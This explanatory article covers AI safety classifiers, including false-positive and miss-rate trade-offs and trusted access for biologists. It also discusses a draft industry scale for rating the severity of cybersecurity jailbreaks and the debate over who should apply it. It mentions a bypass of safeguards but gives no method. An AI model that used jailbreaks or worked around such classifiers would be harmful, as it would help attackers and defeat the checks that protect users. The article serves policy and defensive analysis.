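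Some fallbacks are correct, so fallbacks and false positives can fall by different percentages. If 100 of every 1,000 fallbacks had been correct and all of those remained, an 85% reduction would leave 150 fallbacks, 50 of them false positives. False positives would then have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%.

How many harmful requests the new classifier misses is more important. A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In the made-up example above, raising the threshold enough to cut wrong blocks from 1% to 0.1% nearly quadruples the number of missed attacks. A better classifier might make the same cut without missing more attacks. Anthropic says that its classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it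 checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it published no miss rate from before or after the change, so the 85% figure measures the benefit to users but not any loss of security.

Professional biologists gained much less than other users. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better training can't remove all of the overlap between legitimate and harmful requests, because the same work can serve either purpose. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure.

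Anthropic plans to offer these users trusted access, in which it checks who they are and then applies looser rules. Its Life Sciences Verification Program already gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The share of harmful requests, *h*, is lower among verified users, so the same threshold would block more innocent requests for each attack it stopped. A higher threshold therefore makes sense for that group, as long as attackers can't easily pass the check or take over a verified account.

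### Scoring a jailbreak

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The rating depends on four scores:

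- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is for output that matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works for only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
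- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. Reviewers may then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they may not lower it. However, if capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

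Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have had a way into a vast number of systems whose owners didn't know about the flaw. A technique that could find only that one flaw would score 0 for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the level because that single output would be so dangerous.

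Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to find Log4Shell with a present-day model. Every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that the same model behavior gets a different rating depending on when it happens.

By Anthropic's account, weaker models could reproduce the findings from the bypass that led to the suspension, so it would also get a capability gain of 0 and be rated CJS-0. An official who thought the technique could uncover harder flaws would give it a higher score. Both sides could have used the scale to identify which test they needed to run, though the scale alone wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

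Rating a jailbreak's severity against existing tools is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, since blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere achieves little. But when one company releases a capable model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of every comparable model get lower severity ratings. Each developer can then point to the others' models to justify a low rating, even though attackers as a group have gained a great deal.

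Ratings also go out of date, and the individual scores can move in opposite directions. Discoverability jumps when someone posts a secret technique online, while capability gain falls as other tools improve. Adding the scores can hide differences between jailbreaks. One that greatly helps experts but is very hard to find could get the same total as a well-known one that helps only a little, although the developer might want to respond to them differently.

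The scale has no measure for jailbreaks that produce only unreliable output, but it lowers the capability gain rating if an attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work. This matters less for the newest models, which keep most of their ability when jailbroken.

### Who does the rating?

Resilient Cyber considers the four criteria a reasonable start but objects to developers owning the scale used to grade their own models. Some software companies run the system for scoring flaws in their own products, and they would face the same doubts.

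The draft's rules only partly address this. A developer can't lower a rating after adding up the scores, but it can avoid a high one by giving the jailbreak a 0 for capability gain. That score depends on which other models and tools the developer compares against and how hard it tries to reproduce the result with them. An outside tester could repeat the comparison if the developer shared the jailbreak and the full output. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have been an obvious candidate.

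Researchers who report jailbreaks already run into this conflict. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to his organization, FAR.AI, but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, so less established researchers probably have even less influence. Gleave has an interest in stronger rights for testers, but a shared scale would at least make the two sides' disagreements more specific.

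Resilient Cyber also bases a criticism on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic used CVSS as a template for rating jailbreaks. For years, US government agencies set their deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by CVSS scores. But a score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is connected to the internet, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances. A jailbreak rating could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries.

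Since July the idea has moved from one company's draft to an industry proposal. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble Anthropic's. A common scale would let governments compare jailbreaks across companies, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the Forum had six member companies in June, all of which develop AI.

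Resilient Cyber would prefer to give the work to an independent standards body, such as the security nonprofit OWASP, which is developing its own system for scoring AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project. Developers would still help write the rules, alongside people from NIST, the National Security Agency and companies that buy AI systems, such as JP Morgan.
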